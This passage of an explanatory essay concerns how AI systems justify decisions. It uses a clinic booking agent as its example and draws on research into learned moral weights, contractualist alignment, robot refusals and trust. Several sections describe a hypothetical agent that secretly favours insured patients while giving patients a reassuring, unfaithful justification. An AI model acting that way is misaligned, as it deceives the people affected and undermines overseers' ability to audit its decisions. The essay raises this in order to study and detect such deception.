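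A program could turn each row into a message to Maria, and the message would be faithful, though perhaps incomplete. She could also object to a specific part of the reasoning by denying a fact, disputing a weight, or pointing out something that cancels one of the clinic's reasons, such as that she can't sit in a car for long without help.

The weak point is the source of the inputs. Graff's paper suggests that a trained neural network could supply estimates such as the 0.40 for Maria's need. If the network had learned to rate insured patients as needier, the agent would truthfully report that it had based its decision on need, but the report would not reveal that insurance had affected the estimate.

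### Learning the weights from people

Designers could set the weights themselves or have a program learn them from people's judgments. Utrecht University describes the framework's moral rules as fixed, but says human input can determine which rule weighs most in a given situation. Graff's doctoral thesis sketches how a program could learn the weights with gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks. Gradient descent measures how far a result is from the desired one and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

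Suppose people judge that in the second row Maria should have kept her slot, and score this conclusion at +0.20, whereas the system gave it −0.10. If the system measures its error as the square of the difference, one step of learning is

new weight = old weight − 2*r*(*y* − *t*)*x*

where *y* is the system's total, *t* is the people's score, *x* is the value of the input and *r* sets the size of the step. With *r* at 0.1, the weight on booking first rises from 0.30 to 0.36. The weight on Maria's need rises from 1 to 1.024, and the weight on the other patient's need shrinks from −1 to −0.952. The total moves from −0.10 to about +0.01.

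Even in this simple case, training is difficult. To reproduce Horty's logic, Graff's paper used step functions, which jump from 0 to 1 and are flat everywhere else, so gradient descent has no slope to follow. In 2023 Graff called training such systems "an uncertain aspiration".

The system could also learn moral reasons that the people who taught it did not hold. Booking order gained the most weight in the example only because its input value was the largest, while the people who judged the case may have been thinking only of how ill Maria was. Many varied cases would help to separate the reasons, but the system could still confuse them if patients who booked early also tended to be sicker. It would then offer Maria a justification that matched its calculation but that none of the people who taught it believed. To detect this, people would have to inspect the learned weights as well as the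 verdicts, which is at least possible here because each weight belongs to a named reason.

Even in a limited domain such as bookings, someone would have to remain available to notice the considerations that nobody put in the table.

### Principles that people could accept

Neither logic determines which rules or weights a system ought to have. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, argues that the main task is to find fair principles for AI that people can endorse on reflection despite widely different moral beliefs, rather than to find the true moral principles. He distinguishes this aim from making a system follow instructions, intentions, preferences or interests. The manager might instruct the agent to fill every slot, and Maria prefers to keep hers, but the agent can't learn from either what would be fair to both patients.

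*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) calls the general approach "contractualist alignment". It holds that a system's standards get their authority from an agreement that people with different values could reach on fair and impartial terms. Gabriel and his colleague Geoff Keeling have argued similarly that the principles governing AI systems must be open to public justification. The approach derives partly from Scanlon. Under it, the clinic's agent would assess whether Maria or the other patient could reasonably object to the rule behind the decision, instead of predicting which reply Maria would rate highly.

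People may fail to agree. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* replies that they can still shape which agreements are feasible, and may at least negotiate to avoid the worst outcomes. It adds that systems that exercise power over people need standards that are legitimate as well as fair. A clinic could adopt an excellent rule for urgent cases and still have no right to impose it on the other three clinics that share its scanner.

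Reaching real agreements is also slow. In *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025), Levine and colleagues therefore propose that AI systems approximate the agreements people would reach, using shortcuts when full deliberation would take too much time or effort. For most bookings, the clinic's agent might apply a rule that patients have already accepted. In an unusual case, it might work out what each patient would object to and look for a decision that is justifiable despite those objections. If a mistake could be serious, it could ask the patients themselves.

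The middle option is the riskiest, because the agent would rely on objections it had imagined. Since language models blur the differences between societies, they may predict the complaints of people who resemble those who wrote their training text and miss the complaints of others. If Habermas is right that justification requires actual discussion, even an accurate prediction of Maria's objection can't replace her letter, though it could spare her from having to write one.

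Sometimes the people affected can help to set the weights. *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects* (Kolářová and Schmude, 2026) describes how a local community helped to design a system for distributing donated food. Its members chose how much weight to give travel time, income and access to food. Taking part made them more willing to accept the system's decisions, even when the food went to someone else. They had a better reason to accept them than people who only receive a well-written message, because they knew the priorities and had helped to choose them.

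### Giving a model the reasons for its rules

Developers of language models can tell a model why it should follow a rule. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models and OpenAI's Model Spec set out how the two companies want their models to behave, and both documents explain the reasons for many of their rules.

A model might learn to repeat these explanations without being guided by them. To test this, researchers could train two copies of a model on the same rules, give the reasons to only one, and compare them on cases where a rule's wording and its purpose lead to different answers. Suppose the rule forbids the clinic's agent to discuss one patient's condition with another because patients haven't agreed to it. That reason no longer applies if the other patient is Maria's brother and has asked the clinic to keep her informed. It does apply if Maria asks which ward the other patient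 came from, since the answer could reveal his condition without naming it, even though the rule's wording may not cover her question.

A model that had understood the reason should speak in the first of these cases and keep quiet in the second. If both copies behaved the same way, the explanations would not have changed what the model does, even if they improved what it says. The researchers would also need to check that the copy with reasons hadn't just become more willing to make exceptions in general. An agent that looks for the purpose of every rule can also use that purpose to justify ignoring the rule, so patients who want their records kept private might prefer an agent that just obeys.

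### When a robot justifies an unpopular choice

People seem to respond to a system's justifications however it arrives at them. *The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement* reports three experiments, with 3,596 participants, on robots that face conflicting norms and must break one. Some people will disapprove whatever such a robot does. Explanations stated why the robot had acted, and justifications also stated which norms and values the action upheld. Justifications reduced moral disapproval and restored the robot's perceived trustworthiness more than explanations did.

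They did so even among people who thought the robot had made the wrong choice. The researchers conclude that people can blame a robot for a particular action while still believing it is generally able to make trustworthy decisions. People often treat each other this way. You may think a friend was wrong to report a colleague, but trust her more after hearing that she did it to protect a trainee, because you now know what she cares about.

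The result supports Hadfield's suspicion that people want more than causal explanations. Malle and Phillips also found, in an earlier study, that robots in moral dilemmas kept more trust and drew less blame when they appealed to normative principles than when they gave a correct causal explanation. But these experiments measured what people thought of the robot after hearing its reasons, and none of the participants was in Maria's position, trying to get a decision changed.

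### How a robot should refuse

A robot may also need to justify not doing something. *Stealing Is Wrong... and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully* (Hanson, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) studies commands that a robot has two reasons to reject. In one example, Alice tells a robot to fetch Bob's backpack so that she can try to guess the password on his laptop. The robot shouldn't help her break into the laptop, and its arms are too weak to lift the backpack.

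Each reply has a drawback. If the robot says only that its arms are too weak, Alice may infer that a stronger robot would have helped and that there was little wrong with asking. If it objects only to the break-in, she may overestimate what it can lift. Giving both reasons takes longer and can make the moral one sound less serious, as it does in the paper's title.

To see which reply people prefer, the researchers varied how hard a command was for a robot to carry out and how wrong it was. Participants considered commands telling a small robot called Nao to push, drop or throw a cup at a woman named Gabbie. The cup was empty, full of water or full of hot coffee, which gave nine combinations. Throwing was meant to be the hardest action for the robot, and hot coffee made the command the most wrong. The results suggest that a robot should consistently include the moral reason when it refuses,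 and should add the practical one only in some contexts.

This makes sense if people also learn from a refusal what to expect next time. If the robot says "My arms are too weak", Alice has no reason to expect it to refuse once someone has fitted better motors. She does have a reason if it says "It would be wrong to help you break into Bob's laptop", provided that this is what actually stops the robot. If only the weak motors stopped it, the more popular reply would be misleading. Designers can use participants' preferences to choose what the robot says, but those preferences don't show whether the robot is entitled to say it.

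Hanson and colleagues also care about the wording because a robot that treats a cruel command as merely an engineering problem may make the cruelty seem more acceptable to bystanders. They review evidence that robots can influence people's moral norms, sometimes without anyone intending it. A robot that lectures people over trifles may also become less likeable, as robots did in earlier work when the politeness of their replies didn't match the seriousness of the request.

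### Trust that a justification hasn't earned

If a justification raises trust whether or not it is faithful, a bad system can use one to gain trust as easily as a good system can. The clinic's agent that favours insured patients could tell every patient that the most urgent come first. Most people would find this principle reassuring, and even a patient who disagreed with a particular decision might conclude that the agent was generally sound.

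That conclusion would often be right about a human receptionist. Fluent reasons are weaker evidence for it when they come from a language model, but people have had little practice in giving them less weight.

Good wording may be enough to raise trust. Kasenberg and colleagues showed each of 89 people one of three versions of conversations with their shopping robot. The first used the sentences their program generated. The second had the same content in clumsy English that stayed close to the formulas, so the robot spoke of having broken the rule "always not leave the store and holding thing and not bought thing". The third gave short, vague replies, such as that the alternative would have broken more important rules.

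People who read the fluent version reported more trust that the robot would obey norms in a principled way than people who read the clumsy one, although the robot had the same rules and had done the same things in both. Some of this extra trust may have been reasonable, because people also understood the fluent robot better, and it is sensible to withhold trust from something you don't understand. Trust was also higher with the full justification than with the vague replies, but that difference just missed statistical significance (p = 0.06). The study therefore gives better evidence that wording affects trust than that content does.

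Designers who want deserved trust shouldn't aim simply for more of it. A better measure is whether a justification helps people to tell good decisions from bad ones:

discernment = P(person objects | decision was wrong) − P(person objects | decision was right)

Suppose that when the agent gives no justification, 60% of the patients it wrongly moves complain, as do 40% of those it rightly moves. Discernment, the difference between the two, is 20 percentage points. One message might reduce both figures to 10%. The clinic would have far fewer complaints and probably much higher ratings, but discernment would fall to zero. A second message might leave the first figure at 60% and reduce the other to 10%, raising discernment to 50 points. An experiment that measured only trust or disapproval could make the first message look better, even though the second is more useful.

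Kolářová and Schmude suggest that justifications should state the norms and values behind a system, present more than one point of view, invite challenge and suit the relationship between the institution and the person it addresses. For an Austrian system meant to rate jobseekers' chances of finding work, they drafted a sheet that gives arguments on both sides of whether misclassification could harm people. A clinic that followed this model would tell Maria why urgent patients come first. It would also tell her that its records may be out of date and that patients who get worse after booking can lose out, so she would know which objection to make.

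The same two researchers warn against leaving the checking to the people affected. They compare it to cookie notices, which give users a formal choice that many accept without reading. Individual complaints also can't reveal patterns that no one person sees. Maria might compare the agent's message with her own symptoms and find it convincing, because she can't know who else lost a slot that month or what insurance they had. The clinic has those records, and an outside auditor who could rerun the agent on altered cases would find out what its messages leave out.
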